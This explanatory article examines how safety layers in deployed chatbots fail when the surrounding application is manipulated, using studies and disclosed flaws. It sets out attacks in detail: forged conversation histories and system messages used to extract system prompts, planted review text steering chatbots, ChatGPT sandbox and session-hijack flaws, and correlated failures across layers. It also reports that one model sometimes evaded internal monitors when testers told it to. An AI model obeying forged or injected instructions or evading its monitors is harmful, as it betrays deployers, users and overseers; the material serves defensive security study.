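# How safety layers in deployed chatbots fail when the surrounding application is manipulated

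## What surrounds the model in a chatbot, and where are its safety layers?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, are built on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies surround the model with more conventional software, called the application layer, which shows a chat window, stores earlier messages, adds instructions, looks up information, runs other programs and controls what appears on the screen.

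The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that runs the product built on it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a shop that pays to use OpenAI's model for its customer service is only a deployer. Either may install safety layers, also called guardrails, to stop a chatbot from producing prohibited content or taking prohibited actions. A bypass occurs when a safety layer fails to stop something it should have stopped. Many bypasses need only clever wording, but others depend on a change to the application around the model. Telling them apart requires knowing something about what happens to a message between the user's screen and the reply.

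### The path of one message

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop asks its chatbot whether the brown boots come in size 41. The interface (the web page or app) sends the question to the shop's server, along with something that identifies the customer, usually a login or a session. The server decides whether this customer may use the chat and which limits apply.

The model keeps no memory between messages, so the server fetches the conversation record (the stored earlier messages) and supplies it again each time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled by source: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool. The application, not the model, sets these labels. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the application cuts the history, favouring the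 newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

The system prompt comes next and contains the deployer's standing instructions. The shop might use it to tell the chatbot to discuss only shoes and never promise a discount that isn't on the website. OpenAI calls its business customers "developers", so in its scheme these instructions go in developer messages, and OpenAI may add its own system message above them. When instructions conflict, the model should put OpenAI's fixed rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. The chatbot's earlier replies, tool results and quoted text have no authority by default.

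Answering the question about boots may also require documents, such as a size chart or a returns policy, which the application searches for and adds alongside the question. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (2026) proposes a typical design in which the model receives the user's question, a commanding prompt and some context, and produces text, while other components call functions and run code.

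Some services then choose which model will answer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses that choice as a safety layer. When its classifiers block a cybersecurity request to the Fable 5 model, the application notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Biology questions could trigger a similar switch, often needlessly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

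To find out whether the boots are in stock, the model writes a message to a tool, in this case the shop's inventory lookup. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation as a tool message and calls the model again. This can repeat several times before the model produces a final reply. The application may check that reply before displaying the parts meant for the customer. The customer sees only a question and an answer, though the model may have received several pages of text.

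Even a chat program that runs entirely on the user's own computer has many such handovers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) followed a prompt through such programs and found that different components copy it, reformat it, hold it in memory and write it to storage, so a guarantee of confidentiality at one stage gives little assurance about the next. The study concerns privacy and locally run models, but its observation about handovers applies at least as well to a hosted chatbot, which has more of them.

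### What each safety layer has to go on

Through refusal training, the developer builds a safety layer into the model itself, teaching it to decline prohibited requests. The resulting behaviour depends only on the assembled text, which consists of the system prompt, conversation record, documents and question. The model cannot check who is typing or whether the recorded conversation took place. OpenAI acknowledges that a model running in another company's application cannot determine whether a separate end user exists or what that person sees.

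OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives an idea of how well this layer works alone. OpenAI tested its models without their usual outer safeguards on a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Attacker programs had written the prompts to defeat GPT models, so these refusal rates do not describe everyday traffic. Still, roughly one prompt in twelve got past GPT-6 Astra, and another layer would have had to stop it.

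A prohibition in the system prompt also relies on the model's obedience, with less training behind it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models that were given an explicit list of permitted tools and told to use no others. The best of these instructions still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. A check outside the model, which removed forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, reduced unauthorised use to zero. The experiments used only one instruction template, and better wording might narrow the gap, but the outside check works whether or not the model obeys.

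Classifiers are separate automated systems that judge whether a request or a reply is prohibited. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for business assistants that must keep to their own subject, shows the two usual positions, with one check before the request reaches the model and another after the model has replied. The first check runs before there is an answer to examine, and the second needs the question as well as the answer to interpret the answer properly.

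Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of attempted bypasses from 86% to 4.4%, but it evaluated requests and replies separately, and some harmful replies looked innocent alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that judges each reply alongside the request. In tests by people trying to break the system, the replacement cut successful attempts by more than half but used 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Zhou, Leike and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screen all traffic with lightweight classifiers and pass only the suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computing. Developers also tune classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which is known as a safety margin.

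Most classifiers classify language, which is a limitation once a chatbot can take actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that when Llama Guard, a widely used open classifier, evaluates a command that erases files, its verdict depends on the surrounding text and not on the fact that the erasure can't be undone.

Some newer monitors, called probes, read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Anthropic found that its probes and its external classifiers each caught things the other missed. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses similar signals to pause a reply partway through while a second system checks whether the content is harmful. Only a company that runs the model itself can install a probe, so a business that rents access has to trust the provider to do it.

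Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which a monitor can inspect. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra reviews the reasoning together with the model's actions and the rest of the conversation. It looks mainly for the model exceeding what the user asked for, such as by transferring data without permission, while a separate monitor covers prohibited requests. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI does not apply this monitor to Astra on one of its older interfaces. On another, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can inspect each one but cannot join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI also reports that Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when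 testers told it to.

Access controls decide based on who is asking and what that person is allowed to have, and can ignore the wording. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) places a gate between an assistant and a store of labelled documents. The gate checks the labels and each person's recorded role, so if either is corrupted, it enforces the wrong policy. Developers also apply access control to whole fields of knowledge. For example, OpenAI reserves some help with cybersecurity and biology for organisations and people it has vetted.

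Account enforcement and log review come last on the path and draw on the most information. Reviewers with the logs can detect a pattern across twenty exchanges that a classifier examining one exchange would miss, though usually after the replies have gone out. OpenAI may respond by moving an account to stricter settings, restricting its access, or suspending it. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", since people doing defensive security work can resemble attackers.

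Chatbots have several safety layers because nobody expects any one of them to work every time. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) notes that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones, and that no AI system can be fully secured. Using several layers so that one can catch what another misses is called defence in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's version as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats. Defence in depth works best when the layers fail for different reasons. When several layers miss the same request for a shared reason, it is called a correlated failure. To make this less likely, OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

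### Manipulating the application

Every safety layer described so far acts on a record, label, identity, or piece of text that the application supplies. Application-level manipulation means changing or misusing something in the application layer so that a safety layer acts on false or incomplete information, or does not run. The safety layer may work as its makers intended and still produce the wrong result.

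Suppose the shoe shop's system prompt forbids unpublished discounts, but the chatbot grants one anyway on the false basis that someone had already agreed to it. This can happen in several ways.

| What happened at the shop | Category |
|---|---|
| A customer insists that staff agreed 30% off yesterday, and the chatbot gives way | Jailbreak |
| Someone alters the conversation record so that it contains an offer the chatbot never made | Application-level manipulation |
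| A product review, which the chatbot retrieves, includes a line telling it to honour an agreed discount | Prompt injection |
| A programming error in the checkout applies a discount that nobody entered, without involving the chatbot | Conventional software flaw |
| The shop forgot to delete last winter's sale terms from the system prompt | Deployer's own mistake |

A jailbreak is a bypass that depends on how a user words or arranges requests to the model. The insistent customer made a false claim, and the chatbot acted on it without any change to the shop's software. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify "somewhat more readily" than its Opus 5 does. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 partly to clarify how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. A jailbreak that works across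 a wide range of prohibited requests is called a universal jailbreak, although testers disagree on how wide the range must be.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In the shop example, the source is a stranger's review, and the customer who asked about boots may be innocent. A software flaw is an ordinary programming error, and the security industry has an established process for handling it called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The forgotten sale terms involve no attacker, because the chatbot was following its own outdated instructions.

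Real cases usually fit more than one row. Someone who manipulates the application by altering the conversation record has probably exploited a software flaw to do it. The review is prompt injection alone if the shop publishes anyone's comments and the chatbot retrieves them in the normal way. If the outsider had instead inserted the line into the shop's internal policy documents, it would be both prompt injection and application-level manipulation. A customer might also alter the record and then word a request to rely on the forgery, which involves both the application and the wording. Even the insistent customer succeeds partly because the shop let its chatbot change prices without giving it a way to check what staff had agreed.

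One way to sort such cases is to inspect the application afterwards. If the record, documents, labels and accounts are all as the deployer left them, and only the customer's words are unusual, then those words caused the bypass.

Published sources use these terms inconsistently, which affects how one reads their results. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, which is broad enough to include some manipulation of the application. OpenAI, in its system card, limits the word to adversarial prompts. It also counts a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions as "direct" prompt injection, which the narrower definitions used for the shop would classify as a jailbreak. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, treats prompt injection as an application-level concern. This guidance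 is about where engineers should deal with the risk, and does not mean that every prompt injection involves tampering with the application.

### Developer and deployer

When the shop builds on another company's model, the two companies control different layers. The model's developer controls refusal training, probes of internal activity and any classifiers it runs on its own servers. It can also cut off the shop's account. The shop controls the system prompt, the conversation record, the document store, the tools, its customers' logins and the display.

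Under OpenAI's rules, a deployer can change many of the model's defaults but cannot override OpenAI's system-level instructions or its fixed prohibitions. OpenAI encourages but does not require other companies to adopt some of the commitments it makes for ChatGPT, such as being open with users about the important rules behind the model's behaviour.

Neither company has complete information about a conversation. According to OpenAI, deployers may not know that its system messages exist or what they contain, and may never receive the model's hidden reasoning. A deployer, in turn, can send OpenAI's model any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and the model has no independent copy to compare them with. A deployer may have good reasons to do this, but the accuracy of the record then depends on the deployer.

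Some of the developer's monitoring also depends on the deployer's choices. The shop chooses which OpenAI interface to connect to, which determines how much of the reasoning monitor it gets. It can attach an identifier for each customer, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive person without penalising the whole shop. OpenAI's business customers can also set up alerts that tell their own security staff about a model's suspected misbehaviour.

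The shop bears most of the responsibility for the false discount. A developer can train a model to be more sceptical of convenient claims, but only the shop has the sales records that would show whether anyone agreed to 30% off, and only the shop can make the chatbot check them before it changes a price. By contrast, a developer can judge a dangerous request for prohibited content without knowing anything about the shop's products, though it still relies on the shop to pass on an accurate conversation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the same division of responsibility across the industry, with data suppliers, cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms each able to manage different risks, and finds that these companies share little information with one another.

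## Which parts of the application do safety layers trust?

A safety layer trusts an input when it acts on that input without being able to check it independently. A model trusts the conversation record. Safety layers also trust the system prompt, retrieved content, tools and display components, and the account attached to each request. Usually some other part of the application could check the input, and most known repairs make that part check it.

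### The conversation record

The model and any classifier that judges its replies in context both rely on the earlier messages being real and labelled with their true senders. If messages are fabricated or mislabelled, the model may honour an offer it never made or follow an instruction the deployer never wrote, and the classifier judges the reply against a false record of the conversation.

The best public evidence comes from small websites. Their owners rarely build a chatbot themselves and instead install a plugin that connects the site to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 snapshot of the web. By April 2025 the number of sites had grown to 17,474. The plugins cater mainly to small businesses, but some local governments,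 universities and international airports use them too.

Most of these plugins receive each message as a separate request, with no link to the previous one, so they have to store the conversation somewhere. Some store it on a server, and some use storage provided by the model's provider. Eight of the 17 left it in the visitor's browser, which sent the history back with every new message. These plugins passed the history to the model without checking whether anyone had changed it, so a visitor could add replies that the chatbot had never given. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also add system messages, which take priority over anything a user writes. None of the eight showed the site's owner any sign of the forgery.

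About 8,000 sites, roughly three quarters of the sample, had these eight plugins installed, but many of the chatbots did not work. When the researchers visited 200 sites from their list, they found a functioning chatbot on 125. The most popular plugin, used by about half of the affected sites, was fixed in late 2024, well before the study appeared.

To measure how much forgery helps, the researchers asked chatbots on 300 live sites to reveal their system prompts. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, and adding a forged earlier message raised that to about 55%. They then built a simulated shop selling water bottles and tested 11 models in it, ten times per configuration. One task was to make the sales chatbot write computer code, which is harmless but is not what the shop is paying for. The table gives the average number of successes in ten attempts.

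| The shop's system prompt | Request arrives as a user message | Forged as an earlier chatbot reply | Forged as a system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets no strict limits | 1.0 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Forbids unrelated tasks | 0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Forbids coding by name | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The last column covers only OpenAI's five models, because Anthropic's and Google's accept only one system message. Kaya and colleagues estimate that forging the record makes such manipulation three to eight times as effective. They attribute this to training in which models learn to rank messages by label from correctly labeled examples, which doesn't prepare them for false labels. In these cases the visitor manipulates the application by altering the record, and also words a message to exploit the alteration.

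The multiplier probably does not carry over to dangerous content. Only the system prompt kept visitors from getting free computer code, whereas refusal training and often classifiers also guard against requests for weapon instructions. The models are also old (Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the newest), ten attempts is a small number, and the study left out larger commercial services such as Zendesk.

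The simplest fix is to keep the conversation record on a server, where visitors cannot edit it. The maker of the most popular plugin did this within about two months of hearing from the researchers. If the record has to pass through the browser, the server can sign each message with a secret key, so that any change makes the signature invalid. The maker of the second most popular plugin was reluctant to do either, because some of its customers' systems need to modify messages. It called the problem "a delicate balance". Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery, but the flaw remains.

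### What an application can verify about a conversation

After the record moves to a server, an intruder or other software with permission to write there can still change it. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested what an application can still detect in that situation. They ran 3,249 sessions with small models from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese GLM families. A standard session began with four ordinary exchanges. The researchers then introduced a false claim and used ten more exchanges to see whether the model adopted it.

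Their main defence against a rewritten history is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole stored conversation. The application saves the fingerprint after each exchange and computes it again before the next. If the two differ, someone has changed the record, and the application restores the last clean copy. The application also compares each retrieved document and tool result with a register of expected sources and labels.

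| What the researchers did | Sessions or items in which the checks raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Rewrote the stored history | 126 of 126 on each of two models |
| Forged the stated origin of outside content | 60 of 60 |
| Forged the label on outside content | 60 of 60 |
| Rewrote the history and replaced the saved fingerprint too | 0 of 20 |
| Split a falsehood or a forged chain of reasoning into harmless-looking pieces | 0 of 120 |
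| Changed nothing in the history | 0 of 600 |

The fingerprint check caught every rewritten history because any change to the text changes the fingerprint, whichever model the application uses. The test therefore mainly confirmed that the software worked. The attacker who could also replace the fingerprint escaped detection every time, so the application must store fingerprints where someone who can edit conversations cannot reach them.

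The paper's coverage theorem generalises from these results. It divides the material that reaches a model into stored history, content from outside, and current instructions, and classifies each simple attack by which of these the attacker must be able to change for the attack to work. For example, an attack that would fail if the stored history were locked is an attack on the history. The theorem states that a check designed for the history catches every attack on the history and raises no alarm about anything else. A similar guarantee holds for outside content, but only where the forgery leaves a trace in the record of the content's origin. Both guarantees assume that the attacker does not control the keys, the fingerprints or the software that compares them. The theorem is partly true by definition, as the authors acknowledge, because they define the categories so that every simple attack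 falls into exactly one. Deployers can use it to choose which check to install for which problem.

For instructions in the current message, the authors argue that no check outside the model can catch every attempt to override the rules without also blocking some legitimate requests. A check that does not run the model cannot predict how the model will react to a particular wording, and one that runs it on the suspicious text is vulnerable to the same attack. They present this as an informal argument, not a proof, but their measurements are consistent with it. Four older defences raised false alarms in 35% to 50% of clean sessions, though each was tested on only 20 sessions. Two newer filters, which take account of where an instruction came from, raised no false alarms and kept the model from adopting the false claim in nearly all cases. But when the researchers reworded the instruction to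 remove its usual signs, the filters made no difference, and the model adopted the claim 48% to 50% of the time with them and 49% without. This last experiment used 60 sessions and one model.

A second theorem deals with the split falsehood, a false conclusion that exists only once the model has put several pieces together. Each piece is correctly stored, comes from where it appears to come from and contains no suspicious instruction, so it passes every check. This makes the split falsehood a simple example of correlated failure. Gemini adopted it between 19.5% and 34.1% of the time, and GLM 17.7% of the time. The other construction, which used forged reasoning, never succeeded.

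An intact record can also contain lies. If a customer falsely told the shoe shop's chatbot yesterday that staff had agreed to a discount, and the server stored the message unchanged, the fingerprint will still match today.

Protecting the history had little effect on the models' behaviour in this study. Even with no defence, Gemini adopted falsehoods planted in its own earlier replies at most 3.6% of the time, and GLM at most 5.6%. An explicit instruction to accept the falsehood worked 94% of the time on Gemini and 84% on GLM. The forged records in the plugin study were much more effective, probably because they contained instructions, often under the system label, and not just false facts. The two studies measure different things, and neither measures prohibited content. Giovanny and colleagues counted adopted falsehoods using another model as judge, and human reviewers confirmed its labels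 at least 95% of the time.

The checks lengthened the typical response time by 12% to 14%, missing the paper's 5% target. Computing a fingerprint takes microseconds, so something else may explain much of the delay.

### The system prompt

The model follows the system prompt as if only the deployer could have written it. Someone who can edit the stored prompt can therefore remove or reverse a restriction for every user at once. Changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, affected the public's responses in this way. The forged system messages in the plugin study had a more limited effect. They were added alongside the shop's real instructions and affected only the visitor who forged them.

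Deployers sometimes also assume that nobody can read the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues found four plugins that exposed it in plain text. By forging messages, they also obtained what appeared to be the system prompts of 219 of the 300 live chatbots they tested. About three quarters of these were small variations on public templates, so their owners lost few secrets. But nearly all the prompts included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's purpose, and someone who knows the exact restriction can look for gaps in it. Leaking a password or a customer's details would be more serious, so deployers should not put either in a system prompt.

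An application can protect the system prompt by creating system messages only on its own server and discarding any that arrive from a browser. One of the four plugins that had exposed the prompt quickly stopped doing so. The most popular plugin also gave its customers stricter default instructions, including a ban on coding. In the simulated water-bottle shop, requests correctly labelled as user messages produced no code once the system prompt forbade unrelated tasks, which suggests that stricter instructions are worthwhile. They helped much less against forged messages, so better wording can supplement protection of the conversation record but not replace it.

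### Retrieved content

The deployer assumes that it wrote the text on its own website and that the model will treat retrieved text as information, not as instructions. Neither assumption is safe if a retrieved page includes comments from strangers. A hostile comment can affect customers for as long as the chatbot keeps retrieving it.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined could collect text from a site's pages automatically, and none of the 15 separated the owner's words from those of visitors. To find out how often chatbots take in visitors' text in practice, the researchers selected 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six of the shops displayed customer reviews. Without planting any text, the researchers asked each of these shops' chatbots about a complaint in a review, and 13 supplied details that they could only have got from the reviews. The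 true number may be higher, since the researchers asked at most five questions per chatbot and some chatbots declined to discuss individual customers.

Seven plugins made the problem worse by giving retrieved text the high-ranking system label instead of the low-ranking tool label. A hostile review still works only through its wording, but the plugin maker's mistaken label makes the chatbot more likely to follow it.

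In the simulated shop, the researchers tested a review that tried to make the chatbot promote a rival brand of bottle. When the application attached retrieved text to the end of the system prompt, the attempt succeeded 32% to 41% of the time on average, depending on how strict the rest of the prompt was. Under the tool label, it succeeded about 10% of the time. Some of the more advanced models did worst with text attached to the system prompt, and one obeyed the review every time. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater skill at following system instructions, which extends to instructions planted there. Even with the tool label and a strict system prompt, 5% to 10% of attempts succeeded.

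The simplest fix is therefore to use the right label. Marking where retrieved text begins and ends also helped, though more with OpenAI's models than with others. A deployer can go further and leave reviews out. The researchers built a program that uses a language model to find the parts of a page written by visitors. On ten shopping sites, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

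Checking the origin of documents, as Giovanny and colleagues propose, solves a different part of the problem. In a test with ten sets of planted documents from an earlier study, the attack succeeded 70% of the time without protection and never with the full set of checks. Those documents had no origin record. A hostile review on the shop's product page would probably pass, because the page does belong to the shop.

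Owners may also struggle to find out afterwards what happened, because only two of the 15 plugins showed them which retrieved text had gone to the model. The researchers warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about hostile reviews, but neither had acted by the time the study appeared.

### Tools and display components

A model that calls a tool relies on the tool doing only what its description states. The deployer also relies on the model using the tool only for its intended purpose. If either assumption is wrong, the harm is no longer limited to bad text, because the chatbot can send messages, disclose data or change records.

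The second assumption failed often in the simulated water-bottle shop. The researchers gave the chatbot a tool for alerting staff when customers mentioned certain topics, then tried to make it send a suspicious link to the whole company. Ordinary user messages succeeded nearly 40% of the time on average, and stricter system prompts did not lower the rate. Google's three models and one small Anthropic model produced almost all of these failures, while OpenAI's models almost never failed unless the message carried a forged label. Adding explicit rules to the tool's instructions reduced success by 40% to 75%. Many attacks would still get through, so a stronger fix would be for the application itself to set who can receive an alert, whatever the model writes.

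The first assumption failed in ChatGPT. OpenAI runs the code that ChatGPT writes in an isolated environment that was supposed to be unable to send data to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) disclosed that it could. A single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files, and a custom version of ChatGPT built by an attacker could exploit the same path. The user received no warning because the model operated on the same false assumption that data could not leave (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack needed both a flaw in the application and a prompt worded to use it. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it closed the path on 20 February 2026, according to Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*. Neither company reported any sign that criminals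 had used it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a protection that depends less on the model's judgement. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and to outside services. It became available to large organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists features that the setting removes, including live browsing, file downloads and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injection, so a hostile document may still deceive the model, but the model should then have no way to send the user's data to the attacker.

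The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this design because its restrictions are fixed rules that don't depend on the judgment of an AI system, which an attacker might also deceive. Willison (2026) also inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode only for people at higher risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

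In November 2026 the security company Check Point published a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which its researchers found without having to defeat the model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes their report at length. The weakness was in a component that previews web pages inside a chat. Because a web page can contain running code, OpenAI confined each preview to a sandbox, which keeps code away from the rest of the application and asks for the user's consent before contacting anything outside. The sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed a preview to open a new window outside it. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to do this, but Check Point found an indirect one that it missed. Neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted what happened in the new window.

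An attack could start from a malicious prompt, a custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat, and in the desktop program it could run without a click from the user. Check Point described two main dangers, that an attacker could steal the contents of a chat or use the window for phishing, for instance by showing a fake ChatGPT update that led the user to install malicious software. Check Point did not show ChatGPT producing prohibited text, and the chatbot's refusals and content classifiers had no part in the failure. The attack escaped the sandbox by manipulating the application, though an attack that began with a malicious prompt would also have involved the prompt's wording.

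OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, about seven weeks before the details became public. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the company made the repair on its own servers. The headline states the conclusion of Check Point, which advised organisations to examine the software around the model as well as the model itself. Check Point sells security products and could benefit from that advice, but the case supports it. Lockdown Mode restricted the connections its designers had in mind, but a feature for viewing web pages provided another. The general fix is to give a display component only the permissions it needs, and to recheck them whenever a new protection depends on them.

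### The identity behind a request

Access controls and account enforcement treat each request as coming from the account's owner, or at least as reflecting what the owner wants. If that is false, an attacker gets the victim's permissions, and the logs record the attacker's requests under the victim's account, which the developer may then suspend. Criminals can impersonate the owner with stolen credentials, but flaws in the application can have the same effect without a stolen password.

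A week before the Lockdown Mode disclosure, Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in ChatGPT's page preview. An attacker could publish a conversation through ChatGPT's normal sharing feature and send someone the link. The Hacker News reported that if the recipient opened the preview, the attacker's code ran as part of the ChatGPT website, with access to the recipient's logged-in session. Because this was a conventional software flaw, the attacker did not have to manipulate the model. ChatGPT's servers would have received requests that appeared to come from the account's owner.

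Another case involved the model as well as the application. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports that Check Point found a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts. A planted instruction could make the victim's session secretly carry out a task and send the result to another account. The researchers used it to retrieve data from a connected Gmail account. A permission check would have allowed the Gmail access because the session belonged to the victim, who had connected the mailbox. The check could not have determined whether the victim wanted anyone to read the email.

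A company that rents a model identifies itself to the provider with a secret key. Kaya and colleagues found one plugin, used on more than 130 sites, that exposed this key to every visitor. Anyone who copied it could use OpenAI's models at the site's expense, without the site's system prompt or any filters in its application, and the requests would appear in OpenAI's records as the site's. The key should stay on a server that visitors cannot read. The plugin's maker partly fixed the problem but had not finished the fix after a second warning.

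Repairs to identity have to address both who is making a request and what the account can do. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* that OpenAI released a control called Active Sessions alongside the wider launch of Lockdown Mode. Control over logins can help against an intruder, but it would not have helped in the Gmail case, where the attack ran through the victim's own session. Limiting permissions would have helped there. OpenAI tells administrators of workplaces that use Lockdown Mode to enable only the trusted apps and actions their members need. It also notes that connecting an app to ChatGPT does not override the permissions in the original system, so an employee who cannot open a file there cannot reach it through the chatbot either.

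## Why can several safety layers miss the same request?

Someone who defeats one safety layer usually still has to get past the others, and the case for defence in depth rests on multiplying the layers' miss rates. Suppose a chatbot has a classifier that checks each request, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and another classifier that checks the reply. Each misses 10% of harmful requests. Of 1,000 such requests, the first classifier lets 100 through, the model answers 10 of those, and the last classifier misses one, so the three layers together miss 0.1%.

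Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the calculation to ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, which together would fail once in ten billion. They are writing about AI safety methods in general, but chatbot designers reason the same way. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers for government chatbots, arguing that each additional layer makes a successful attack "exponentially less likely", though the paper also tries to allow for some overlap between them.

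The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's miss doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too. In the example, the model has to refuse 90% of the 100 requests that the first classifier let through. But those requests are likely to be more ambiguous or better disguised than the original 1,000 were overall, and whatever got them past the classifier may also work on the model. Dung and Mai point out that, in the extreme case, ten techniques that always fail under the same conditions protect no better than one.

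### A small shared weakness

Suppose instead that 5% of harmful requests defeat all three layers for a shared reason, while each layer still misses 10% overall. Of 10,000 harmful requests, 500 pass every layer for that reason. Each layer also misses 500 of the other 9,500, or about 5.3%. If those remaining misses are independent, one or two more requests pass all three layers (9,500 × 0.053³ ≈ 1.4). The total is about 501, or 5%, which is fifty times the original estimate.

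| Of 10,000 harmful requests | Each layer misses | All three miss | All four miss, if a similar layer is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 5% of requests defeat every layer | 1,000 | 501 | 500 |
| Layers always fail together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Testing each layer separately would give 10% in every row, so a developer with only those results couldn't tell which row applied to the product.

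*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) gives the general formula. If a share γ of requests triggers a failure common to all three layers, and the layers miss other requests at rates ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, the chance that every layer misses is at most γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂ε₃. Improving individual layers shrinks the last term, but the bound never falls below γ. With γ at 5%, improving the layers one at a time cannot guarantee a combined miss rate of 1% under this model, so a developer who needs that guarantee has to reduce what the layers have in common.

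How often two layers miss the same request depends on each layer's miss rate and the correlation between their misses, ρ. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of requests, the share they both miss is exactly p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). Two layers that each miss 10% of requests would both miss 1% with no correlation and 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

### How much real layers overlap

The 2026 textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Researchers have begun to measure what a layer is worth.

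Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safety layers on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might try to take, such as running a command. Of these, 560 should have been blocked. The layers were a list of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about six misses, but they shared 29, or 5.2% of the dangerous actions. The rule list missed more on its own (13.4%), but only seven dangerous actions got past both it and one of those judges, close to what independence predicts.

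In Yang's results, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rule list plus one judge was equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. Judges from different companies overlapped almost as much as judges from the same one. The rule list plus a judge probably did better because the list doesn't use a language model, so it makes different mistakes from the judge.

Safety layers that make different mistakes can still miss the same request if they make too many. The rule list missed 53% of a set of actions that mostly involved cloud services, which its rules did not cover well. Adding cloud rules reduced its overall misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The combined system was therefore no safer, although testing the rule list alone would have shown a clear improvement.

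The results also depended on how Yang counted referrals to a human. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of any layer, if those referrals counted as caught, and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The second figure applies to a deployer that has nobody to review referrals.

Nobody in Yang's study adapted their actions to get past the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used an adaptive attacker that searched for wording to defeat up to seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. The attacks were jailbreaks and did not manipulate the application. One safeguard, a separate guard classifier, provided most of the protection, and with it in place only 2% of harmful requests succeeded. The researchers then removed it to see how well the other six worked together. Tests of each safeguard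 alone suggested that 47% of requests would get past all six, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so adding the other five reduced the success rate by only about seven percentage points.

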